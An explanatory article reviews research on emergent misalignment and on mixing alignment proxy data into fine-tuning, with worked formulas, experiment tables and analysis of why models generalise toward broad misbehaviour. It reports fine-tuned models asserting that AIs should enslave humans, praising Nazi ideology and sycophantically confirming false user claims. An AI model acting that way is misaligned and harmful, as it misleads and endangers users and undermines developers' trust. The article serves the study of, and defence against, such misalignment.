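# Why Fine-Tuning on a Limited Alignment Dataset Does Not Guarantee an Aligned Model

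## What is an alignment proxy dataset, and why do developers need one?

An alignment proxy dataset is a limited set of examples of good behaviour, used in training to stand in for good behaviour everywhere. When developers fine-tune a language model, they train an existing model further on task data, which are examples that teach it a new skill or manner. They add the proxy data in the hope of protecting the model's general alignment, which is its good behaviour in situations that neither the task data nor the proxy data covers. A proxy dataset may hold only a few hundred questions with good answers, while the finished model will be asked a vast number of questions that resemble none of them.

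### Fine-tuning and the loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token on very large collections of text. Instruction tuning trains it on instructions paired with correct responses. Preference alignment then trains it to produce the kind of answer people accept rather than the kind they reject. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of a pretrained model on new data, such as legal or medical text.

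Training needs a number that says how wrong the model is, and for language models that number is usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

loss = −log p(correct next token)

The chapter illustrates next-token probabilities with the words "So long and thanks for". An imaginary model with a vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the average loss over many tokens. A low loss on a dataset therefore means that the model assigns high probability to the responses in that dataset, but the loss doesn't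 measure how the model responds to prompts outside it.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which many fine-tuning experiments use. A model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

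If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 12,288 × 12,288 matrices. Full fine-tuning changes about 151 million numbers in each of these, whereas LoRA with r = 4 trains about 98,000. By correcting only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, with results at least as good as those of full fine-tuning.

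### Overfitting and KL divergence

The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from. The test distribution is the range the test examples come from, and it may be wider. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples at the expense of other cases. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani et al.) describes this as a common result of fine-tuning, in which the model becomes too specialised in the task, or in incidental features of the training data, and generalises less well.

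Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back some examples from the same source as the training data and testing on those. But a model trained on medical questions can do well on held-back medical questions and still have changed for the worse on questions about money. To detect that change, developers need a stronger kind of held-out evaluation, one that tests the model in situations unlike those in the training data.

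It also helps to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the fine-tuned model's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. Take the four probabilities above as P. If fine-tuning moves "all" from 0.44 to 0.40 and "that" from 0.08 to 0.12, the divergence is about 0.01. If it swaps the two, so that "that" gets 0.44 and "all" gets 0.08, the divergence is about 0.61. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A KL penalty adds this quantity, computed on chosen prompts, to the training loss, so that moving away from the original model on those prompts has a cost. The cross-entropy loss on a written example depends only on the probability of the one token that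 the example contains. The KL divergence depends on all of them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour far outside that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every response contained a security vulnerability, with no comment or explanation pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to code by asserting that AIs should enslave humans or by praising Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers use the term "emergent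 misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

The 20% figure comes from the main test, which asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. According to the supplementary notes by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers discarded answers too incoherent to assess. Because the questions were few and chosen to reveal the problem, the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

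In control experiments, models trained in much the same way on secure code showed no similar misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. Similar misbehaviour was also absent from models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the training responses matters, as well as their content.

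In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, one referee objected to the word "emergent" and pointed out that, on a second set of questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The referee also doubted that practitioners would train a production model on insecure code. Later results partly answer these objections. Betley and colleagues report a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, though the effect is nearly absent in weaker models. They also cite other researchers who found misalignment rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The objection about realism is stronger, since all of these datasets were deliberately made bad.

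Two simple precautions do not seem to help. One is to stop training early, after the model has learned the skill but before it becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, every ten steps during training and concluded that stopping early was unlikely to work. The other is to make the update very small, but emergent misalignment has appeared even with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter (r = 1 in the formula above).

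### Why developers add examples of good behaviour

It is often hard to tell which data is unsafe to train on, so developers cannot rely on excluding it. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which fine-tuning on risky economic decisions, which seemed benign as training data, left a model with a preference for conspiracy-theory media. The paper adds that a dataset may have unnoticed flaws, and that some behavior is useful in one setting but dangerous in others. Its example is a model that manages workers, which might benefit from modest power-seeking within that role. In such cases the developer wants to keep the task data and limit what else the model learns from it.

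Adding good examples is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning an already misaligned model on a few hundred benign samples restored its alignment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own responses according to a score. They mixed in a small share of conversations that exercise traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without those conversations. Many of the benchmarks covered domains and tasks absent from the added data.

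Proxy data often consists of "helpful, honest and harmless" (HHH) examples. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase as a working definition of an aligned AI. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task. An honest model gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty, including about itself. A harmless model avoids offence and discrimination and declines to aid dangerous acts. The criteria can conflict, as when a user wants help with something harmful, and Askell and colleagues call them "at least somewhat subjective". To test models against these criteria, they wrote roughly 200 comparisons between better and worse responses. Azarbal and colleagues later used about 300 HHH samples for training.

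The same work by Askell and colleagues gave an early hint that how a model receives a few good examples matters. They placed 14 example conversations before the user's question as a prompt. None showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet larger models with the prompt also did better on the harmlessness test. Fine-tuning on so few examples works differently. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not immediately predict 64, although it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Askell and colleagues found that prompting can beat fine-tuning when the alignment dataset is very small. To keep the prompt's effect without including it each time, they trained the model to match the original model's probabilities with the prompt, using KL divergence as the loss.

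### Why the examples cannot cover everything

People can enter almost any text into a language model, so a developer cannot list in advance every situation it will face. It is also hard to pick out the few that matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. If a developer had asked those experts which examples to add to an insecure-code dataset, they probably would not have suggested questions about ruling the world.

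The spread of bad behaviour is partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the distance between a prompt and the bad training data, measured in the model's internal activity, strongly predicts how badly the model behaves on that prompt. This could help a developer decide which prompts to test first, but the developer can't measure the distance for prompts that users haven't written yet.

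Good examples alone also do not determine how a model will behave in situations the examples do not cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of aligned behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

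*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the difficulty using learning theory, the mathematical study of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. Ordinary learning theory concerns how many examples a learner needs to do well on one fixed task. The paper's framework, Aligned-PAC, concerns how many proxies a learner must observe to do well on a whole family of them. Each proxy has its own examples, loss and threshold for an acceptable result. Any guarantee depends on how well the family represents what the developer wants. It also depends on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones, even if the developer collects more examples.

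### Three goals and one measure

Azarbal and colleagues use the term selective generalisation for training that improves a model's capabilities broadly without causing broad misalignment. They divide this aim into three goals. One of their experiments, in which the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, illustrates these goals.

- Task performance is skill at the task itself, here finding common divisors.
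- Capability generalisation is the spread of that skill to related problems, such as finding the remainder after a division.
- Aligned generalisation is good behaviour beyond the examples, such as correcting a user who states a false medical fact.

In the training data, the user sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right, so a model could learn to agree with whatever a user says. The proxy data consisted of exchanges in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

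A developer can estimate task performance from held-back task examples and check related skills on problems with known answers. Aligned generalisation is harder to measure. By definition it concerns situations outside the training data, so a developer cannot tell from any score on that data whether the model has achieved it. Developers can monitor the loss on the proxy data during training, but they may mistake a low value for a sign of general alignment.

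Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Low loss on the proxy data may likewise stop being a good measure of alignment once a developer trains on that data. Suppose a model has never trained on the capital-city corrections but still gives them high probability. It probably has some general tendency to correct mistakes, since nothing else would explain the score. After the model trains on them, the same score could also mean that it has learned to correct people about capital cities specifically. Azarbal and colleagues report cases where a model overfits to the proxy data at the expense of general alignment.

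## Does mixing alignment data into fine-tuning keep a model aligned?

Mixed fine-tuning, or interleaving, is the simplest way to use proxy data. The developer mixes the good examples into the task data and trains on both with the ordinary loss. Researchers disagree about how well this works. In one experiment with bad medical advice, about 300 good examples did nothing to protect a model from emergent misalignment, but in another, about 270 removed more than three-quarters of it.

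### An experiment in which mixing failed

The negative result comes from Azarbal and colleagues, who in July 2025 compared seven ways of using a limited proxy dataset. They kept the dataset below a quarter of the size of the task data and accepted that it would not cover the situations where misbehaviour appears. They chose these limits because a developer with a real model would face similar ones.

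They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice. Training on this data alone causes emergent misalignment. The goal was a model that still gave harmful medical advice but behaved well on everything else. Such a model isn't desirable in itself, but it is a convenient test case for selective generalisation.

The proxy data consisted of HHH examples. Azarbal and colleagues report about 300 in the main text and 221 in an appendix. The appendix appears to count unique examples, so the higher figure may include repeats.

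The researchers measured general alignment with the broad questions that Betley and colleagues had used. They measured task performance by asking eight reworded questions from the medical dataset and counting how often the advice was bad. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so the researchers treated every answer below 80 as misaligned.

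Mixing in the HHH examples left general alignment slightly lower than training on the medical data alone. Results varied little from run to run, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers then raised λ, the weight on the proxy data's loss, to give each good example more influence on the parameters. General alignment improved, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. The HHH examples could therefore provide some protection, but ordinary mixing did not give them enough weight to do so. Azarbal and colleagues add that other researchers, working independently with the same medical dataset, also found mixing less effective than a KL penalty.

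### Sycophancy from arithmetic

In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model from Google, with about 2 billion parameters, on the greatest-common-divisor problems described earlier, in which the user's proposed answer is always right. The model became better at finding common divisors and at calculating remainders, a task not mentioned in the data. It also became more sycophantic, meaning it confirmed the user's false statements more often.

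A model might confirm a false statement because it doesn't know the correct answer. To exclude such cases, the researchers first asked each question directly and counted only those that the model answered correctly. For example, it counts as sycophancy if the model names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who proposes Sydney. By this measure, sycophancy rose on common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical questions, and it rose more on mathematics than on capitals or medicine.

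The proxy data here was the set of capital-city corrections. Azarbal and colleagues conclude from each experiment that including the proxy data was not enough to prevent the misbehaviour, and that weighting the data heavily enough to prevent it reduced both task performance and how well the skill generalised to related problems.

The arithmetic results point in the same direction as the medical results, but they are much weaker evidence and cannot settle much on their own. The researchers trained the model six times with each method, using different random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide even for training on the task data alone. This small model's behaviour therefore varies a good deal even without proxy data. Both the medical and arithmetic datasets also had a bias that a researcher could spot by reading them, and Azarbal and colleagues caution that results may differ for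 data with subtler flaws.

### An experiment in which mixing worked

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Their defenses are meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer's data may cause emergent misalignment without looking dangerous, so such a company would want a safeguard it can apply to every training run.

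They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size as Qwen3-8B, on four datasets of 5,400 examples each. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The proxy data were ordinary helpful answers on a wide range of subjects, drawn at random from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mainly synthetic collection of requests and responses. In the main experiments, they added proxy data equal to 5% of the task data, or about 270 examples, and spread it evenly through the task data.

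GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to the eight main questions from Betley and colleagues, each in three formats. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment, the same cut-off as before, and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to these general questions for the 7B model and a larger 32B model. The "selected" columns use a method of choosing examples that the next part of this section explains.

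| Task data | 7B, no mixing | 7B, 5% random | 7B, 5% selected | 32B, no mixing | 32B, 5% random | 32B, 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 4.18 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.33 | 0.79 | 40.83 | 3.21 | 4.01 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 4.42 | 1.48 | 35.42 | 11.33 | 7.89 |
| Security | 26.25 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 40.83 | 5.26 | 5.68 |

The smaller model still learned its task, giving misaligned answers to medical questions 52.00% of the time with mixing and 51.73% without. Mixing also did little harm to useful skills. Kaczér and colleagues trained the same model to answer questions in Faroese, and it scored 40.90% with the added examples and 41.60% without. An even smaller model that learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning scored 91.30% with mixing and 90.66% without.

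These are large improvements, but random mixing did not fully restore the original behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the 7B model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. After training on medical advice with 5% good examples, the rate was still more than fifty times as high. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences between columns mean little. Low rates on ordinary questions also may not hold for other prompts, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on diluted bad data can still misbehave when a prompt resembles that data.

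Kaczér and colleagues also varied the amount of random data from 1% to 50%. On the 7B model, every increase reduced misalignment further for all four datasets, and even 1%, or 54 examples, reduced it by between a third and two-thirds. The larger model needed more, since 1% reduced its misalignment after legal, medical or security training by only about a quarter to a third. After medical training, it took 20% random data to bring the misalignment rate down to about 3%.

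However, adding more random data made the answers less coherent. With medical task data, the judge found 11.21% of the 7B model's answers incoherent without mixing, 13.33% with 5% added and 29.57% with 50% added. The scoring rule doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the misalignment figures can fall because harmful answers have become incoherent.

With 5% added, misalignment fell by about 15 percentage points while incoherence rose by 2, so lost coherence explains little of the improvement. With 50% added, misalignment fell by 19 points and incoherence rose by 18, so lost coherence may explain much more of it. This is less of a concern for the larger model, whose misalignment after medical training fell from 35.42% to 1.29% with 50% added, while incoherence rose only from 5.42% to 7.79%.

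### Choosing examples by the perplexity gap

Kaczér and colleagues suspected that some good examples protect a model better than others. Many ordinary answers, probably including an explanation of how to boil an egg, would look much the same whether an aligned or a misaligned model wrote them, so training on them does little to push the model away from misbehaviour. The useful examples should be those that an aligned model is likely to write and a misaligned model is unlikely to write.

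Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, measures this kind of surprise. It is low when the model gives high probability to the text. To compare two models on the same text, the researchers adapted a method for selecting training data that Robert Moore and William Lewis published in 2010.

They first trained several models to be misaligned on purpose, none of them on the dataset under test. Then they took each candidate question and answer and computed the average loss per token on the answer, once for the original aligned model and once for each misaligned model. The score for an example is

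s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

Here L_mis is the loss averaged over the misaligned models, L_aligned is the loss of the aligned model, and ε is a small positive constant. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned models scores about 0.5, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.1 scores about 0.05. The constant keeps short answers from dominating the ranking when their loss under the aligned model is close to zero.

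Simply taking the highest-scoring responses produced too many refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed any response with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

On the 7B model, 5% of examples chosen this way reduced misalignment by an average of 94.3% across the four datasets, compared with about 87% for random examples. The bigger advantage was in coherence. With medical task data and 50% selected examples, misalignment fell to 0.08%, the same as before fine-tuning, and 12.07% of answers were incoherent, compared with 29.57% for the same amount of random data. Most of the reduction in misalignment on the smaller model therefore seems to be real.

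The method also worked when the task data was insecure code, which the scoring models had not been trained on. The researchers scored the candidates with models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice, and the selected examples still cut misalignment from 4.01% to 0.30%. Scoring adds little computation. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 hours of processor time, compared with about 80 hours for the hundred fine-tuning runs that could reuse the scored candidates.

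On the 32B model, the benefit of selection was less clear. With 5% proxy data, selected examples did better than random ones for code and medical advice but slightly worse for legal and security advice. With 50%, they did better for all four. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to know whether selection helps a large model when there is little proxy data.

### Why similar amounts of data gave different results

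The medical experiments in the two studies resemble each other in many ways, but they differ in several details that could matter.

| | Azarbal and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B |
| Good examples | about 300 (or 221), HHH | about 270, WildGuardMix |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini |
| Misaligned if | alignment below 80 | alignment below 30 and coherence above 50 |
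| Effect of mixing | general alignment slightly lower | misalignment down from 19.75% to 4.42% (7B) |

The number of good examples cannot explain the gap. The bad medical advice probably can't either, because both teams seem to have got it from the same source. Azarbal and colleagues thank the researcher James Chua for sharing the datasets they used to make Qwen3-8B misaligned, and Kaczér and colleagues took their medical data from work that Chua led.

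The difference in cut-offs is a more likely cause of the disagreement. Suppose training on bad medical advice alone produces an answer that scores 20, and mixing in good examples raises the score to 60. Kaczér and colleagues would record a success, because the score has crossed 30. Azarbal and colleagues would record no change, because both scores are below 80. Mixing could remove the openly harmful answers but leave many mediocre ones, and the two studies would then disagree about the same model. Rescoring both sets of answers at both cut-offs would test this.

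The choice of judge probably matters less. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same answers and, with a cut-off of 30, agreed closely about which were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues checked some of their results with GPT-4o and found that absolute scores could shift but the ranking of methods stayed the same. Neither check included GPT-4.1-nano.

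The HHH examples may also have been flawed. A commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post about their study asked how HHH data could make a model less aligned, and suggested training on that data alone to check for misalignment. One of the researchers replied that the dataset probably had problems. It came from a collection of paired responses in which one is better than the other. A response can be preferred just because the other is worse, and some of the preferred responses were "not that aligned on their own".

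Azarbal and colleagues also report in an appendix that mixing worked better when they replaced the HHH data with a more diverse set of safety examples. The model, task data and evaluation stayed the same, so at least part of the original failure must come from the particular HHH examples. But poor quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because giving the same examples more weight improved general alignment. If the responses were simply bad, more weight should have made alignment worse.

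In the reply to the commenter, the researcher also mentioned that the HHH responses did not come from the model being trained, which makes them off-policy data. A model trained on such data has to learn the style and habits of the responses along with their good behaviour, and it may learn mostly the style and habits. The researcher thought it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with on-policy data, meaning responses written by the original model itself.

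Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own proxy data, keeping the WildGuardMix requests but having the original model write new responses. With medical task data and 5% proxy data added, misalignment on the 7B model was 4.50% with the model's own responses and 4.42% with the ready-made ones. On the 32B model, the rates were 11.38% and 11.33%. The model's own responses did help with coherence, lowering the share of incoherent answers on the 32B model from 7.42% to 4.25%. Off-policy data can evidently work well, so the origin of the HHH responses does not by itself explain why mixing failed.

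The 2026 paper *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates the disagreement using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports that no single property of the added data explains the conflicting results. Much of the gap comes from the evaluation, because the standard questions are short and lengthening the prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in both model sizes.

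Prompt length does not obviously explain why Azarbal and Kaczér disagree, since both took their general questions from Betley and colleagues. But it does make both results less certain, because a method may do better or worse on the long prompts that many users write than it does on short questions.

The paper also uses a model's activations to predict whether a set of added examples will prevent emergent misalignment. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. The prediction is based on a region of this space that the researchers identified. When they reformulated harmless data to fall inside the region, misalignment dropped substantially on both models. This fits with the success of the perplexity gap, since both methods choose or change examples according to how models respond to them. It also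 suggests that a developer may not be able to recognise good proxy data just by reading it.

Differences in response length in the training data can also mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. A comparison between two proxy datasets could be misleading in the same way if one contains longer answers.

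Researchers could reduce these problems with broader tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that methods for measuring emergent misalignment have changed little since the first experiments. It replaces the single rate with separate results for eight kinds of misbehaviour, based on 3,202 test items. It also includes models trained on matching harmless data and a measure of lost ability, which would help researchers tell whether a model has become safer or incoherent.

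### Mixing in later experiments

More recent studies support the view that the kind of good data matters at least as much as the amount. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a large public dataset. The ratio of good to bad data was twenty times that in the main experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. Yet 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The conversations clearly did not keep the model aligned, though this figure doesn't show how much worse it would have been without them.

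Removing bad examples barely helped. When Epifano deleted half of the bad medical advice, leaving two good examples for every bad one, the rate was still 26.3%. When a language model instead replaced that half with correct answers to the same questions, the rate fell to 14.1%. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice gave a rate of 26.8%, while correcting it gave 19.5%. Deleting that quarter and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, so good medical answers seem to help even when they don't correct a particular mistake.

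Correction suits a developer who wants to remove errors from their data. It would not have suited Azarbal and colleagues, because they wanted to keep the narrow behaviour that a model learns from the bad data.

Epifano's 28.5% is hard to reconcile with the rates of about 1% or less that Kaczér and colleagues reached after adding 50% good data. The studies used different medical data and different conversations. Epifano also trained only one rank-1 LoRA adapter, in a single layer, while Kaczér and colleagues used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Such a small adapter may be unable to learn bad behaviour in medicine separately from good behaviour elsewhere. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by repeating either experiment with the other's adapter setup.

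Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also compared kinds of proxy data in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, which also makes it misaligned, and mixed in other examples as 1% to 33% of the training data. Some runs added ordinary harmless data, and others added the model's own answers to questions about itself, including whether it is conscious. The self-descriptions reduced misalignment more. Tagade and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad data disrupts the model's picture of its own character and that the self-descriptions help to preserve it. They made this comparison with only one model and one kind of task data.

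The same study suggests that timing matters. When Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on good data after the bad data, its average score on four measures of misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions and an exercise in recognising its own writing all worked about equally well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* similarly found that a few hundred good samples can repair a misaligned model, though the response-length problem that Rao and colleagues found is a reason for caution about very quick repairs.

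Training on good data beforehand was much less reliable. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was first trained on correct financial or medical advice, later training on risky financial advice left it more misaligned than it would have been without the first round. A developer therefore can't assume that examples which repair a model afterwards will also protect it in advance. Repairing a model may also remove a narrow behaviour the developer wants to keep, along with the misalignment.

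All the experiments so far used task data with an evident flaw or bias. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested mixing with task data that was good in its own context. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples in which sharing or keeping data is appropriate, such as retaining research data so that others can check the results. The models then also recommended sharing or keeping private data, such as the personal information that a mobile app collects. The share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

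To prevent this, the researchers added 500 to 4,000 general safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Misalignment stayed high, even with four times as much safety data as task data, and it did not fall steadily as they added more. Aligned examples about privacy reduced it substantially. But a developer who relied on the standard emergent-misalignment questions would have seen little reason to add them, because the models trained on data sharing gave misaligned answers to those questions less than 1% of the time.

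## How can a model fit the alignment data without becoming aligned elsewhere?

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training examples, but more than one pattern of behaviour can fit them. Suppose a developer mixes bad medical advice (the task data) with a few hundred good answers to other questions (the proxy data). A model could fit both by following a narrow rule, "behave well except on prompts like the task data", or a broad rule, "behave badly except on prompts like the proxy data".

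| Prompt | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Like the task data | bad answer | bad answer |
| Like the proxy data | good answer | good answer |
| Anything else | good answer | bad answer |

### Two rules with the same loss

Mixed fine-tuning, with or without extra weight on the proxy data, minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_proxy

where each term is the average loss on one dataset. Suppose two versions of the model, one following each rule, give the same probability to every response in the training data. Both terms are then equal, so the total loss is equal too, whatever the value of λ. No term covers the prompts in the last row of the table. Testing on held-back proxy examples doesn't help either, because both versions pass. How the finished model behaves on all other prompts depends on which version training happens to reach. That in turn depends on the original model and the training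 method. Real models don't follow such clean rules, but the two extremes make the problem easier to see.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity with preferences about cheese. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 8B models on identical conversations that favoured, for example, cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. One model had previously trained on documents that gave the first explanation, and the other on documents that gave the second. After the cheese training, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

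Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built competing rules into a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model started as a roughly even mixture of the two. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. This raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

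The paper also analyses what happens when two rules earn the same reward. Let rule i have probability wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ) and average reward rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average reward of the whole mixture. Training by gradient ascent changes each η at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). If rules 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, then

d(η₁ − η₂)/dt = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄)

This is positive if rule 1 starts out more probable and the mixture still contains worse rules, so the ratio w₁/w₂ grows even though both rules earn the same reward. This toy model assumes fixed rules and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuning directly. But it shows how a small initial advantage can determine which solution training favors when several do equally well in training.

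### Why training tends towards broad misbehaviour

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo and Turner, 2025) compared a broadly misaligned model with a narrowly misaligned one. This research update was followed by a paper that makes the same argument, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

The researchers obtained the general solution by ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on advice in other subjects, such as finance. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They produced both solutions in three ways, using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32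 adapter, or a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations).

Soligo and Turner then scaled each trained update up and down to compare how well the two solutions fitted the bad medical advice. The general solution fitted it better, reaching a lower minimum loss than the narrow one. It also usually reached that minimum at a smaller parameter norm, meaning a smaller overall change to the model.

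The general solution was also more robust. The researchers disturbed each update x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

At the same noise level ε, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every setup. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned again. Some models trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the update.

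Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medicine. In a comment on the update, one of the researchers suggested that this may be because a narrow model needs something like a gate to detect medical questions, and the gate's mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the general model always gives the next token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 on 95% of tokens, but its gate fails on the other 5%, where it gives 0.001. Its average loss is 0.91, even though it does better on most tokens.

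Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the gate should rarely fail. This objection seems strong, and the researcher had not yet tested the gate explanation. The measured differences in loss and robustness don't depend on that explanation.

Training also seems to reach the general solution reliably. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps at each stage. When one run had lower training loss than another, its alignment score on 320 questions about harmful topics was at most about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The runs varied little besides the schedule, so other changes to training might still find a better solution.

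### Why would a model learn an exception for the proxy data?

The general solution in these experiments has no exceptions because its training data contained only bad medical advice. Once a developer adds proxy data, a model that misbehaves everywhere no longer fits the training data. The general solution then needs its own gate to detect prompts like the proxy data. If gates are hard to learn, that difficulty should count against the general solution as well as the narrow one.

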